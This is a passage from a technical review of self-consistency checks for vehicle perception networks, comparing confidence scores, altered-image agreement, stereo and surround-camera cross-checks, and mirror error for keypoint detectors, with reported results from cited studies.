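Engineers can prepare a vehicle's monitor for disturbances they foresee, such as camera noise at night, by adding artificial noise to labelled images and fitting the monitor on those. The gain of 0.067 suggests that the artificial noise need not match the real noise exactly. But if the labelled images included nothing like a film of dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar kind of glare, the monitor cannot be used to tell whether a change between copies is a warning or a side effect of the alteration.

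A fixed rule could avoid the fitting. Software can estimate how noisy an image is without recognising anything in it, so a monitor could rely on the blurred copy above a certain noise level and on confidence otherwise. Kalita and Singh did not test such a rule. It would also handle only noise, a problem its designer had already foreseen.

With a threshold set on clean images, the no-flip rule certified at most 0.8% of corrupted images, compared with up to 3.3% of clean ones in the same runs. None of the certified labels changed in this test, although the formal guarantee does not cover corrupted images.

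Kalita and Singh also built a simple alarm to detect the shift itself, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on shifted images and on unshifted ones, for which chance is 0.5. The alarm reached 0.72 with the consistency score and 0.94 with confidence. Confidence may be too high on noisy images and still fall enough to show that the images have changed.

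### Objects outside the known classes

A classifier has to choose one of its classes even if the image shows none of them. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. Kalita and Singh gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, which are more similar. They measured how well each score separated these images from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

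Confidence did better than consistency in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.890 against 0.841 on the house numbers and 0.853 against 0.844 on CIFAR-100. Before the experiments, Kalita and Singh had correctly predicted that consistency would not win on CIFAR-100 and would not beat two specialised detectors on the house numbers.

A consistency score computed from the noisy copy alone reached 0.910 on the house numbers and beat confidence in 39 of 42 runs, which they had not predicted. Because they tried several scores, the result needs confirmation on other data. An alteration that exposes one kind of problem may also miss another. The same noisy copy was of little use against manipulated images, with an AUROC of 0.583 at the smallest size of manipulation, compared with 0.829 for all six alterations together.

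### Manipulated images

Deliberate manipulation is the clearest case of misleading confidence, because the attacker alters the image to make the network favour a wrong class. Kalita and Singh tested their score against an attack that ignored the consistency check. At the smallest limit on how much each pixel could change, the score separated manipulated from untouched images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that manipulated images usually received higher confidence than untouched ones, so a monitor that used high confidence as a sign of reliability would usually have rated the manipulated images as more reliable.

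In this test, measuring how far the network's internal embedding moved under the same six alterations was a better detector than the consistency score, at 0.91. A label or confidence value summarizes the embedding, so it can stay the same while the embedding moves.

In earlier studies, attacks were easy to detect when the attacker didn't know about the check. Feature squeezing, combining several squeezed copies, detected 98% of manipulated digits and 85% of manipulated images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on around 5% of ordinary images. Bahat and colleagues used only a mirrored copy and obtained AUROC values between 0.94 and 0.98 on three classifiers. On ImageNet, their AUROC was 0.966 for manipulated images but only 0.852 for the network's ordinary mistakes. Results on manipulated images are therefore a poor guide to how well a check finds the errors a car makes in normal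 traffic.

An attacker who knows about the check can evade it. Bahat and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten earlier detection methods, most of which worked well against uninformed attackers. In Kalita and Singh's test, an informed attacker could make manipulated images more stable than ordinary ones, which made the detector perform far worse than chance. But the attack then changed the network's answer in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with at least 98% for an attacker who ignored the check. Kalita and Singh tried only one informed strategy, and warn that a stronger one might avoid this drop in success.

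Bahat and colleagues instead let the manipulation grow as large as the attack required and measured its size. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. Attackers who knew about the check evaded its plain version in 93% to 100% of cases, with changes still too small to see. The researchers then sharpened the softmax outputs before comparing them, so that the few highest-ranked classes dominated the comparison. This reduced evasion to 53% for a mirrored copy and 55% for a slightly enlarged one, but only to 84% for a slightly shifted one. With the mirrored copy, the average change to the image was visible and about ten times as large as for an attacker who ignored the check.

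The two results are compatible, because limiting the size of the manipulation makes more attacks fail, while attackers without that limit visibly damage the image. Visible damage deters an attacker only if someone inspects the images, and nobody inspects a car's camera images before the car acts on them. About half of the informed attackers also got through. Xu and colleagues likewise say they can't guarantee that an informed attacker will fail.

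### From single images to whole datasets

An engineer may also want to know how often a network is right in a new city, without needing to know which answers are wrong. Labelling thousands of local images would show this but is expensive. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) examined whether self-agreement can be used instead of labels in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*.

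Their measure, effective invariance, compares an image with one altered copy. Let $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ be the network's confidence on the original and on the copy:

$$EI = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if the predicted class is the same}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two matching answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 score 0.85, while two matching answers with confidences of 0.3 score only 0.3. The dataset's score is the average over all images. Deng and colleagues altered the images by rotating them 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which avoids recalculating pixel values, or by removing their colour.

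They ran 150 ImageNet classifiers on the standard test set and on seven harder ones, which included sketches, paintings, blurred photographs and photographs chosen because another network had misclassified them. Classifiers with higher scores were usually more accurate on both the standard set and the harder ones. For rotation, the correlation between score and accuracy was above 0.9 on all four sets for which they list exact values.

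Deng and colleagues also tested individual classifiers on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. For each of the three classifiers in the main experiment, the correlation between score and accuracy was above 0.93. They conclude that the score could predict a network's accuracy on new, unlabeled data.

Including the network's confidence in the measure matters a lot. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ignores whether the network is sure of its answer. A larger divergence should go with lower accuracy. In the same comparison across classifiers, its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the standard test set but between −0.30 and +0.13 on three harder sets. Networks often produce nearly flat probabilities for both the original and the copy of a hard image, so the divergence is small however often the network is wrong. Average confidence alone also predicted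 accuracy less well than effective invariance on the harder sets.

### An estimate in percentage points

Kalita and Singh estimated accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images using average thresholded confidence. In this method, the engineer takes labelled images from the original source and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy. The share of new, unlabelled images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. For example, if a network is right on 90% of the labelled images, the engineer sets the threshold so that 90% of them exceed it. If 74% of the new images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

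With confidence as the score, the estimates were off by 0.049 on average, or about five percentage points. Using the consistency score instead raised the average error to 0.124. Taking the average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 0.091, which was also lower than with the consistency score.

This is compatible with the 2022 result because the two studies measured different things. A correlation is unaffected by constant offsets and wrong slopes. Suppose a network's true accuracy in three cities is 90%, 70% and 50%, and the estimates are 95%, 85% and 75%. The correlation is perfect, yet the estimates are 15 points too high on average. To estimate accuracy from effective invariance, an engineer would first have to fit a line on several labelled datasets, and that line would have to hold for the new dataset.

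Effective invariance falls when confidence is low, whereas Kalita and Singh's score falls only when the label or the confidence changes between the original and the copies. The barely trained network described earlier, with an average confidence of 0.255, therefore got almost the same consistency score as a fully trained one. Its effective invariance under the same mild alterations would be about 0.25 at most, which would rank it among the worst networks even though it is right almost four times out of five.

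### The same question for detectors

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* estimates the average precision of detectors on unlabelled datasets. It criticises an earlier method that randomly disturbs the detector's internal features and measures how far the boxes move. That method needs a second run and gives a slightly different result each time. It also ignores confidence, so it overrates unreliable boxes.

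The proposed replacement combines two scores from a single run. The first is the consistency between kept and discarded boxes described earlier, with most weight on low-confidence boxes. The second measures how many of the overlapping candidates have high confidence. A linear formula turns the averages of these scores into an estimate of average precision. Its coefficients come from labelled datasets and artificially corrupted versions of them, so the method needs labels for calibration but not for the new dataset.

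Manoharan and colleagues offer a simplified proof that better detectors agree with themselves more. Suppose an image contains one object, and the detector finds it on each altered copy with probability $p$, independently of the other copies. Two copies then give the same result with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which rises with $p$ as long as $p$ is above one half. Manoharan and colleagues present this as intuition for an idealised setting. The independence assumption carries the argument, and repeated errors violate it. A detector that misses the same 10% of objects on every copy always agrees with itself, so it scores better than one that misses a random 5% on each copy.

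Their experiment on street images also shows that the success rate rises when close calls are left out. When they required only a small difference between two detectors' scores, the detector with the better score also had the higher F1 in 75% of the images kept. Requiring a larger difference raised this to the 95% mentioned earlier, and a still larger one raised it to 100%. The share of clearly decided images that remained fell from 67% to 36% and then to 21%.

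### Why a good average may not find a single error

A score can predict accuracy across datasets perfectly and still be useless for single images. Here is an invented extreme case, in which every image in a dataset receives the same score:

| Dataset | Score of every image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.95 | 95% |
| Rain | 0.80 | 80% |
| Fog | 0.60 | 60% |

The average score equals the accuracy in all three rows. But in fog, the 60 images in every hundred that the network gets right have the same score as the 40 it gets wrong, so the AUROC within that dataset is 0.5. The fog made every output less stable, including the correct ones. An engineer could use the score to decide that the network needs more training on foggy images, but it could not help the car identify which pedestrian detections are likely to be wrong.

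The reverse can also happen. If fog lowers every image's score by 0.3 but leaves their order unchanged, the score separates right outputs from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but an estimate based on a fixed threshold becomes far too low.

A correlation across networks is even weaker evidence about a single image, because the networks differ in many ways at once. Deng, Gould and Zheng found that networks trained on more data tended to be both more accurate and more invariant. The extra data may improve accuracy and invariance separately, in which case invariance would indicate a better-trained network but provide no information about its remaining errors. They also warn that networks with rotation invariance built into their design may not follow the pattern. Such a network would give the same wrong answer for every rotated copy of an image it gets wrong.

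With few networks, one unusual case can also create a correlation. Among the 13 networks in Kalita and Singh's mixed set, consistency on clean images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness, measured as how much better a network did on corrupted images than its clean accuracy would suggest. One badly trained network produced most of that correlation. Without it, and with the expected accuracy recalculated, the correlation was 0.19 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clean accuracy alone predicted the networks' ranking on corrupted images almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

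Some good predictors of dataset accuracy can't be computed in full for a single image. Deng, Gould and Zheng later contributed to *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 label-free scores, none of which requires an altered copy. The best scores combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. A network that confidently labels every image in a varied dataset "car" has high confidence but no dispersity.

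The nuclear norm was the most reliable of the 12 scores. It is the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of class probabilities per image, and the method then scales this sum. For two images and two classes, the scaled score is 1 if the network is certain and assigns the images to different classes, 0.71 if it is certain and assigns them to the same class, and 0.5 if it is completely undecided about both. The difference between 1 and 0.71 comes entirely from comparing the two images. With only one image, the score measures only how concentrated that image's probabilities are, which the network's confidence already shows.

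## Stereo pairs and overlapping cameras

A second camera adds a new observation of the scene, which an altered copy of an image does not. Suppose a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus produces exactly the same image in a car's camera as a real pedestrian standing between the car and the bus would. Every flipped, blurred or brightened copy would also be the same, so no check based on copies could tell the photograph from the person. In the image from a second camera half a metre to the side, the real pedestrian would appear in a different position against the bus, but the photograph would not.

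The second camera also has its own lens and sensor. Random noise differs between the two images, so specks that push the network towards a wrong class in one image are absent from the other. Dirt on one lens affects only that camera, but fog, darkness and low sun affect both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundant sensors may not be enough when their disturbances are correlated, or when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them.

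The same trained network processes the images from both cameras. If its training data contained no overturned lorries, the second camera only supplies another picture of something the network has never learned to recognise.

A small experiment suggests that a new viewpoint changes which errors occur. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, gave neural networks up to five flat projections of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than separate training data or different architectures did, though the errors remained far from independent. The experiment compared several networks, and a single network would probably repeat its errors more often across views.

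### How much two stereo images differ

The size of the shift between two stereo images follows from the pinhole model, the standard description of a camera without strong distortion. As Kumar, Eising and colleagues (2022), in *Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving*, write it, a point at distance $Z$ and sideways position $X$ appears at $fX/Z$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A second camera that points the same way from a distance $B$ to the right sees the same point at sideways position $X - B$. The disparity $d$ is the difference between the two image positions:

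$$d = \frac{fX}{Z} - \frac{f(X-B)}{Z} = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

The distance $B$ between the cameras is the baseline. The table uses a focal length of 720 pixels and a baseline of 0.54 metres, close to those of the stereo cameras that recorded KITTI.

| Distance | Disparity | Difference in viewing angle | Width of a pedestrian 0.5 m across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 77.8 pixels | 6.2° | 72 pixels |
| 20 m | 19.4 pixels | 1.5° | 18 pixels |
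| 60 m | 6.5 pixels | 0.5° | 6 pixels |

At 20 metres, the two cameras view a pedestrian from directions that differ by only about 1.5 degrees. They record the same side of the body in the same pose and light, so the two images are nearly the same apart from the shift. An unusual pose or piece of clothing that makes the network fail on one image will probably make it fail on the other.

The right image in a stereo pair is similar to a shifted copy of the left, with different noise and a slightly different background. A shift of one pixel can change a convolutional network's output, so some disagreements between stereo images may come from the shift alone. Running the network on the left image and a shifted copy of it could reveal those disagreements without a second camera.

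The short baseline also limits how well the cameras can detect differences in depth. If a real pedestrian stands 20 metres away and the bus is three metres further on, their disparities are 19.4 and 16.9 pixels, a difference of 2.5. With cameras only 63 millimetres apart, the difference would shrink to 0.3 pixels. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) used a stereo rig with that baseline to check depth networks, which estimate distances from a single image. Its 404 photographs, which included misleading surfaces such as a screen showing a video, fooled the twelve networks in 33.4% of cases. The second camera could determine which interpretation was right for only a minority of the images, and the system gave no answer for the rest.

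### Moving a box from one image to the other

Before a monitor can compare two stereo detections, it has to shift one of them by the disparity. If a pedestrian at 20 metres spans x = 500 to x = 518 in the right image, the matching box in the left image should span about 519 to 537. Without the shift, the two boxes don't overlap.

Wide objects are easier to match. Disparity and apparent width are both inversely proportional to distance, so their ratio is always the baseline divided by the object's real width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, the shift is 30% of the box's width at every distance. The unmoved boxes have an IoU of 0.54, enough to match at a threshold of 0.5. Two boxes of equal size that differ only by a sideways shift have an IoU above 0.5 as long as the shift is less than a third of their width. To match at that threshold, a pedestrian's box must therefore be moved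 to within 6 pixels of the correct position at 20 metres and within 2 pixels at 60 metres.

The monitor isn't given the distance in advance, so it has to calculate the disparity from the images. A box also contains background, which has a different disparity. Ramanagopal and colleagues take the median over the box, which is less sensitive than the mean to errors in individual pixels. If the pedestrian at 20 metres fills 60% of the box and the rest shows a wall at 60 metres, the median is the pedestrian's 19.4 pixels and the mean is 14.3. But if the pedestrian fills only 40% of the box, the median is the wall's 6.5 pixels. The monitor then places the box 13 pixels from where it should be and raises a false alarm. Before taking the median, software can discard unreliable disparities by matching the images in both directions, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

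### The stereo check of 2018

In the final 2018 version of their paper, Ramanagopal and colleagues describe their system as the first, to their knowledge, to find a detector's errors automatically in unlabelled driving images. The method works with any detector that processes single images, but the three they tested date from 2015 to 2017, so the results do not show how current detectors behave.

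The system keeps only boxes above a confidence threshold, which was 0.5 for two of the detectors. The third, Faster R-CNN, needed a threshold of 0.98 because it produced many false boxes with high confidence. After moving the right image's boxes, the system pairs them with the left image's boxes using the Hungarian algorithm, with a minimum IoU of 0.5. It treats each unpaired moved box as a possible missed object.

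They looked only for missed cars, not false detections, partly because a test driver easily notices when a car brakes for something that isn't there.

Many candidates are not missed cars. The detector may have reported a phantom in the right image only, or the disparity may have been wrong. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, therefore estimates which candidates are real. It receives 11 numbers for each:

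- the box's horizontal and vertical position, width, height and confidence;
- the number of left-image detections that overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence;
- the same three values for the other moved boxes that overlap it.

The overlaps help because a moved box that shares 45% of its area with a confident left-image detection is probably a badly placed box around the same car. The overlaps, position and size contributed most to the stereo filter's decisions in the tests.

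They trained the detectors and the filter on images from a computer game and tested them on real street images from KITTI. The table gives average precision, first for the detectors and then for the list of candidates.

| Detector | Detecting cars | Candidates, unfiltered | Candidates, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

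Without the filter, every candidate counts equally, so the average precision should be close to the share of candidates that are real misses. That would mean about four in ten disagreements were false alarms for SSD and about two in ten for RRC, the most accurate detector. The filter improved the list of candidates for all three detectors, with the largest improvement for Faster R-CNN.

These scores cover only the candidates, so they don't give the share of all missed cars that the check found. For example, a detector might miss 100 cars in the left images and find only 20 of them in the right images. A filter that ranks those 20 above every false candidate would have a perfect average precision of 1, even though the other 80 missed cars were never candidates.

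The paper contains indirect evidence about that share. Ramanagopal and colleagues added the cars they had found to the detectors' outputs and recalculated F1. The added cars included those found with a second cue, which tracks objects from earlier images of the same camera. F1 rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC.

If there were no false boxes, F1 would be $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the recall. RRC's recall would then have risen from about 72% to 78%, so the two cues together would have recovered about a fifth of the cars it had missed. The same calculation gives about 11% of the missed cars for SSD and 4% for Faster R-CNN. False boxes among the detections or the additions would make the true shares larger, so these estimates are low. They still suggest that many misses can go undiscovered even when average precision is high.

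The two cues found largely different errors. For RRC on KITTI, the stereo cue flagged 1,509 errors and the temporal cue 1,335, but only 493 were the same. A tracker can keep following a car that the detector found a moment earlier and then missed, while the stereo cue works only if the detector can find the car in the other image at that moment. Neither cue helps with a car that the detector misses in every image.

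The evaluation also ignores small objects, those less than 25 pixels high, for which disparity errors matter most. With a focal length of 720 pixels, that excludes 1.5-metre-tall cars more than about 43 metres away.

Ramanagopal and colleagues also didn't compare their filter with the detector's own confidence, only with the unfiltered candidates. If a car's score fell just below the threshold in the left image, a lower threshold would have found it without a second camera. Their results don't show how many of the missed cars had a low-scoring box in the left image, or how many would have been exposed by a shifted copy of that image.

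### Where surround cameras overlap

Surround cameras together cover the whole area around the car. Singh and Bankiti (2023), in *Surround-View Vision-based 3D Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put the typical number at 6 to 12 per vehicle. The cameras' fields of view overlap mainly to avoid blind spots, so the shared areas are small, and a check between neighbouring cameras can find errors only there. For example, six cameras that each cover 72 degrees have a combined field of 432 degrees, so two cameras see the same thing across 72 degrees, a fifth of the full circle. Roh, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *ORA3D*, similarly put the overlap in such systems at less than 20%.

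Detectors also perform worse in the overlaps. In *Graph-DETR3D*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras. They used FCOS3D, which processes each image separately and estimates each object's position in space. Its mean average precision, the average over object classes, was 32.2% outside the overlaps and 22.6% inside them. The main reason is that objects in an overlap lie at the edge of an image, which often cuts off part of them. Such objects are usually close to the car, so errors can be dangerous. Roh and colleagues add that lens distortion changes how objects near the edges look.

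A check in these areas therefore covers few objects, but the detector is often wrong about them. This gives the check more errors to find, but the detector is also more likely to fail on both cameras' images at once. Agreement in the overlaps is a poor guide to the detector's performance in the middle of an image, where conditions are easier.

The views from neighbouring cameras differ much more than those from a stereo pair. If two cameras are two metres apart and a pedestrian stands five metres away, their directions to the pedestrian can differ by about 22 degrees. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares the change of perspective between adjacent cameras to the change from one driving dataset to another.

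Wider lenses create larger overlaps. Kumar and colleagues describe systems with four fisheye cameras, at the front, the rear and on each wing mirror, whose fields of view exceed 180 degrees. Four fields of 180 degrees add up to 720, so these cameras would cover each direction twice on average if the car's body didn't block them. However, fisheye lenses strongly distort the image. A rectangular box fits a curved object badly and includes a lot of background, so the overlap between two boxes is less meaningful. Software can correct the distortion, but this narrows the field of view and leaves artefacts near the edges, where the cameras overlap. According to Singh and Bankiti, fisheye cameras are also useful only up to a few tens of metres.

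### Mismatches without an error

Comparing detections from two surround cameras requires the cameras' relative position and rotation, which calibration determines. Singh and Bankiti write that calibration allows a one-to-one mapping between the pixels of two cameras, but this also requires the distance to the point each pixel shows, because one pixel corresponds to a line of points in space that appear at different places in the second image.

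Software often estimates the distance by assuming that the road is flat and finding where the object touches it. If a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 720 pixels, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 54 pixels below the horizon. If the car brakes and its nose dips by half a degree, the feet appear only about 48 pixels below the assumed horizon, and the estimated distance rises to 22.6 metres. In a second camera two metres to the side that points the same way, the transferred box is then about 8 pixels out of place. The pedestrian is only 18 pixels wide, so the IoU falls to 0.36 and the monitor raises an alarm even though both detections were perfect.

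An error in the calibration has a similar effect. If the second camera has turned sideways by half a degree since its calibration, every transferred box is off by about 6 pixels. The consequences depend on the distance:

| Distance of the pedestrian | Width of the box | IoU after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 36 pixels | 0.70 |
| 20 m | 18 pixels | 0.48 |
| 40 m | 9 pixels | 0.18 |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that each sensor still appears healthy when such a fault occurs. The pattern of mismatches can help identify it, because a rotated camera shifts all the boxes in the same direction, while a missed object leaves the others in place. A monitor could therefore track the median offset between matched boxes and report a calibration fault separately. A small sideways rotation affects a stereo check less, because the shift it measures from the images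 already includes the rotation.

The cameras also have to record at the same moment. A pedestrian running across the road at 3 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is about 11 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. If one camera lags the other by a tenth of a second, the IoU of the two 18-pixel-wide boxes falls to 0.25, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

Comparing positions on the road in metres avoids some of the problems with small boxes. The nuScenes benchmark, for example, matches a detection to a labelled object if their centres are within two metres. A tolerance this large allows for many projection errors, but it can also hide missed detections. If two pedestrians walk side by side and each camera finds a different one, the monitor pairs the two detections and fails to detect either miss.

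Lidar can supply the missing distances. *AmodalBox* (2026), a system that labels objects in driving data automatically, links objects in different cameras if their outlines contain enough of the same lidar points. Small objects are still hard to link. *Hard-Region Supervision* (2026) shows one randomly chosen moment from five cameras in the Waymo driving dataset. Its method recovered almost all the objects that spanned two cameras, but missed a few very small ones and linked one wrongly. Human annotators had also failed to link some of the small objects.

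Occlusion can make two cameras' outputs differ even when both are correct. For example, a van may block the front camera's view of a pedestrian whom the side camera can see. A monitor can check for occlusion by comparing the pedestrian's distance with that of whatever the front camera sees in the same direction, and raise no alarm if that object is nearer. But a wrong distance estimate could then make the monitor ignore a real missed detection. The car should react to the pedestrian in either case, because one camera has detected a person.

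Long vehicles cause trouble for a similar reason. Singh and Bankiti show a limousine that extends across three images. Each image shows a different part of it, so the boxes can all be correct for the visible parts and still mark different places on the road. A monitor has to allow for objects that touch the edge of an image, and these may be most of the objects in a narrow overlap.

### Networks that combine all cameras

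Many newer networks don't produce a separate output for each camera. DETR3D, which Roh and colleagues use as their starting point, takes six images at once and returns a single list of objects. Lift, Splat, Shoot (LSS) estimates the distance to what each image shows and places it on a shared overhead map of the surroundings. The part of the network that reports objects uses only this map. If two cameras give conflicting evidence about a pedestrian, the network resolves the conflict internally, and a monitor that receives only the final list has no separate outputs to compare.

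Stereo detectors can have the same limitation. Some take the left and right images together and learn to use the depth information without producing a separate depth map. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) notes that this makes it harder to add a second detector based on geometry as a safety backup.

Developers may also use agreement between viewpoints during training. *Viewpoint Equivariance for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023) adds a training objective that favors consistent predictions across viewpoints, and this improved detection. Such training could make a later monitor that looks for disagreement less effective, because the network might repeat more of its errors across viewpoints.

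A network that combines the cameras doesn't necessarily use the second view well. Chen and colleagues reported that DETR3D's mean average precision on nuScenes was 32.9% outside the overlaps and 23.3% inside them, almost the same drop as for FCOS3D. Roh and colleagues found that such networks tend to recognise objects in each image separately, which leads to extra false detections in the overlaps.

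Software can still get two outputs to compare by running the network on different groups of cameras. With six cameras in a ring, one run could use the first, third and fifth, and another the second, fourth and sixth. Neighbouring cameras are then always in different groups, so both runs cover every overlap, each from a different camera. If the car acts on the output from all six cameras, the check needs two extra runs. The check should ignore everything outside the overlaps, where one run has no image.

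A network trained with all cameras may fail when some are missing. *RESBev* (2026) tested four networks that produce overhead maps under three levels of simulated camera failure. The scores are the IoU between the predicted and true maps, in percent.

| Network | All cameras working | Mildest failure | Middle level | Most severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 11.2 |
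| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 7.2 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 23.9 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the network can't map an area that no working camera sees. The figures don't separate this loss from errors in areas that another camera still sees clearly, which are the errors that would cause false alarms. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) likewise warns that networks that tightly combine sensors can be brittle when one is missing, and lists several designs that cope better.

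A network that copes very well with missing cameras may be unsuitable for another reason. With the addition that *RESBev* proposes, LSS scored 28.4 at the mildest level of camera failure and 28.3 at the most severe. Losing more cameras hardly changed the score, so the network must have drawn much of its information from something other than the current images. Two runs on different groups of cameras could agree because they share that source, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the two groups confirm each other.

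*MIC-BEV* (2025) describes an experiment similar to this check, using roadside cameras. It ran a combined network twice on the same images, once with all cameras intact and once after blurring or blocking one of them. The scenes had four cameras, so others could still see the affected objects. The experiment measured the weight the network gave the degraded camera, to find out whether the network relied on it less. It did not test whether a change in the output reveals an error.

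### Few recent measurements

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well disagreement between two cameras exposes one detector's errors. Recent systems usually merge the cameras' outputs instead. *AmodalBox* removes duplicate boxes from neighbouring cameras, which reduces the average number of boxes per labelled moment from 18.7 to 13.8 and raises mean average precision by 2.2 points. Merging is sensible for producing labels, but the final list no longer shows whether one camera or two found each object.

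Other work leaves the conflicts unresolved. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a robot that has to pick out its user's own objects. The system searches each camera's image separately and sometimes marks different objects in different views. The paper proposes a check across cameras as future work. Studies that measure disagreement often compare different kinds of sensor. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, compares camera and lidar detectors.

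*Indoor Asset Detection in Large Scale 360° Drone-Captured Imagery* (2026) comes closer to testing one network from many positions. It combined the results of a single detector, OWLv2, across viewpoints, which recovered objects the detector had missed in some images and suppressed false detections that appeared only rarely. OWLv2's own errors still caused some misses and false detections. The drone photographed each room from many more positions than a car's cameras have at once.

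Nagao and Machida provide the most relevant recent measurements for cars, although they aim to choose good combinations of detectors and cameras for voting. They propose two measures that separate shared errors from other errors. For each image, they list all real objects and all false detections. Coverage is the share of these items that at least one version of the output gets right, and certainty is the share that all versions get right, both averaged over the images. For example, if two cameras both find one object, only one finds a second, and neither finds a third, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

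The same two numbers can describe a monitor. The difference between them, here 1/3, is the share of items on which the cameras conflict and a comparison can raise an alarm. One minus the coverage, here also 1/3, is the share on which both cameras are wrong, and a comparison can raise an alarm on these items only if the two wrong outputs differ. An engineer can calculate both shares from labelled images of the overlap, after excluding objects that only one camera can see. Nagao and Machida took their measurements in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the labels. Real cameras would add calibration errors, delays and dirt, which make the comparison harder.

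## Depth and keypoint networks that report no confidence

The finding that self-agreement adds little information beyond a network's confidence comes mainly from classifiers, whose first run already provides a margin between the top two classes. A depth network, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows, usually outputs a single number per pixel. An output of 24 metres does not indicate whether 18 metres would have been almost as plausible. Many programs that locate keypoints, such as elbows or the corners of the eyes, likewise output only coordinates.

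Kalita and Singh's inequality relates label changes to the margin, so it has no direct counterpart for networks that output depths or keypoints. When the first run gives no indication of its reliability, disagreement with a second run is useful if it predicts errors better than chance. But engineers can also train a network to estimate the error in each number it outputs. This estimate serves as a confidence score, so disagreement with a second run then has to be compared with it rather than with chance.

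### Mirror error

Yang and Patras (2015) introduced a check for keypoints in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* The software locates the keypoints in an image and in its mirrored copy, then mirrors the second set back. It also has to swap the names, because a left elbow in the original looks like a right elbow in the copy. The mirror error is the average distance between the two sets:

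$$e_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert x_k - x'_k\rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of keypoints, $x_k$ is the position of keypoint $k$ in the original, and $x'_k$ is its position in the copy after mapping back. Suppose a program places the left wrist at (300, 200) in an image 640 pixels wide, and the right wrist at (352, 204) in the copy. The second point maps back to (288, 204), 12.6 pixels from the first. Yang and Patras divide by the size of the body or face so that people close to the camera don't get larger errors.

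Putting the true positions in place of $x'_k$ gives the alignment error, which requires labels. The two errors rose and fell together on all four test sets:

| Task | Test set | Images | Correlation with alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body joints | Buffy | 205 | about 0.6 |
| Body joints | Parse | 276 | about 0.6 |
| Body joints | LSP | 1,000 | about 0.7 for both programs |
| Facial points | 300W | 689 | 0.64 to 0.74 for four programs |

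A correlation of 0.7 means that the mirror error accounts for about half of the variation in the alignment error. The body-joint programs had been trained on images that included mirrored ones, and their average accuracy scores on original and mirrored images differed by less than one percentage point. Their outputs for an individual image and its mirrored copy could still differ widely. At the wrists, the mirror error was around 18% of the body's size for one program and 20% for the other.

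The mirror error also identified difficult faces well. For each program, Yang and Patras selected the 150 images with the largest mirror error and the 150 with the largest alignment error. More than 70% of the images appeared in both sets, compared with 22% expected by chance.

Yang and Patras then used the check in a program that starts from several rough guesses of a face's shape and refines them in steps. An earlier version restarted with new guesses if the results differed too much after a tenth of the steps. Their version restarted when the finished result had a large mirror error. Both rules caught 63% of the bad results, but 65% of the restarts triggered by mirror error were justified, compared with only 25% under the older rule. The other 37% of bad results passed the mirror check, either because the program made a similar error on the mirrored copy or because the difference fell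 below the threshold.

These programs predate deep keypoint networks, and the paper doesn't compare the mirror error with a confidence score. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (2026) uses another kind of consistency, for rigid objects, based on the fact that rotating an object doesn't change the distances between its corners. A small classifier receives measures of how well the predicted keypoints fit the object's known shape, and it detected failures better than methods that use only the uncertainty of the keypoints. Because the known shape comes from outside the network, this check can expose an error that the network would repeat on a mirrored copy.

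### Flipped depth maps against other uncertainties

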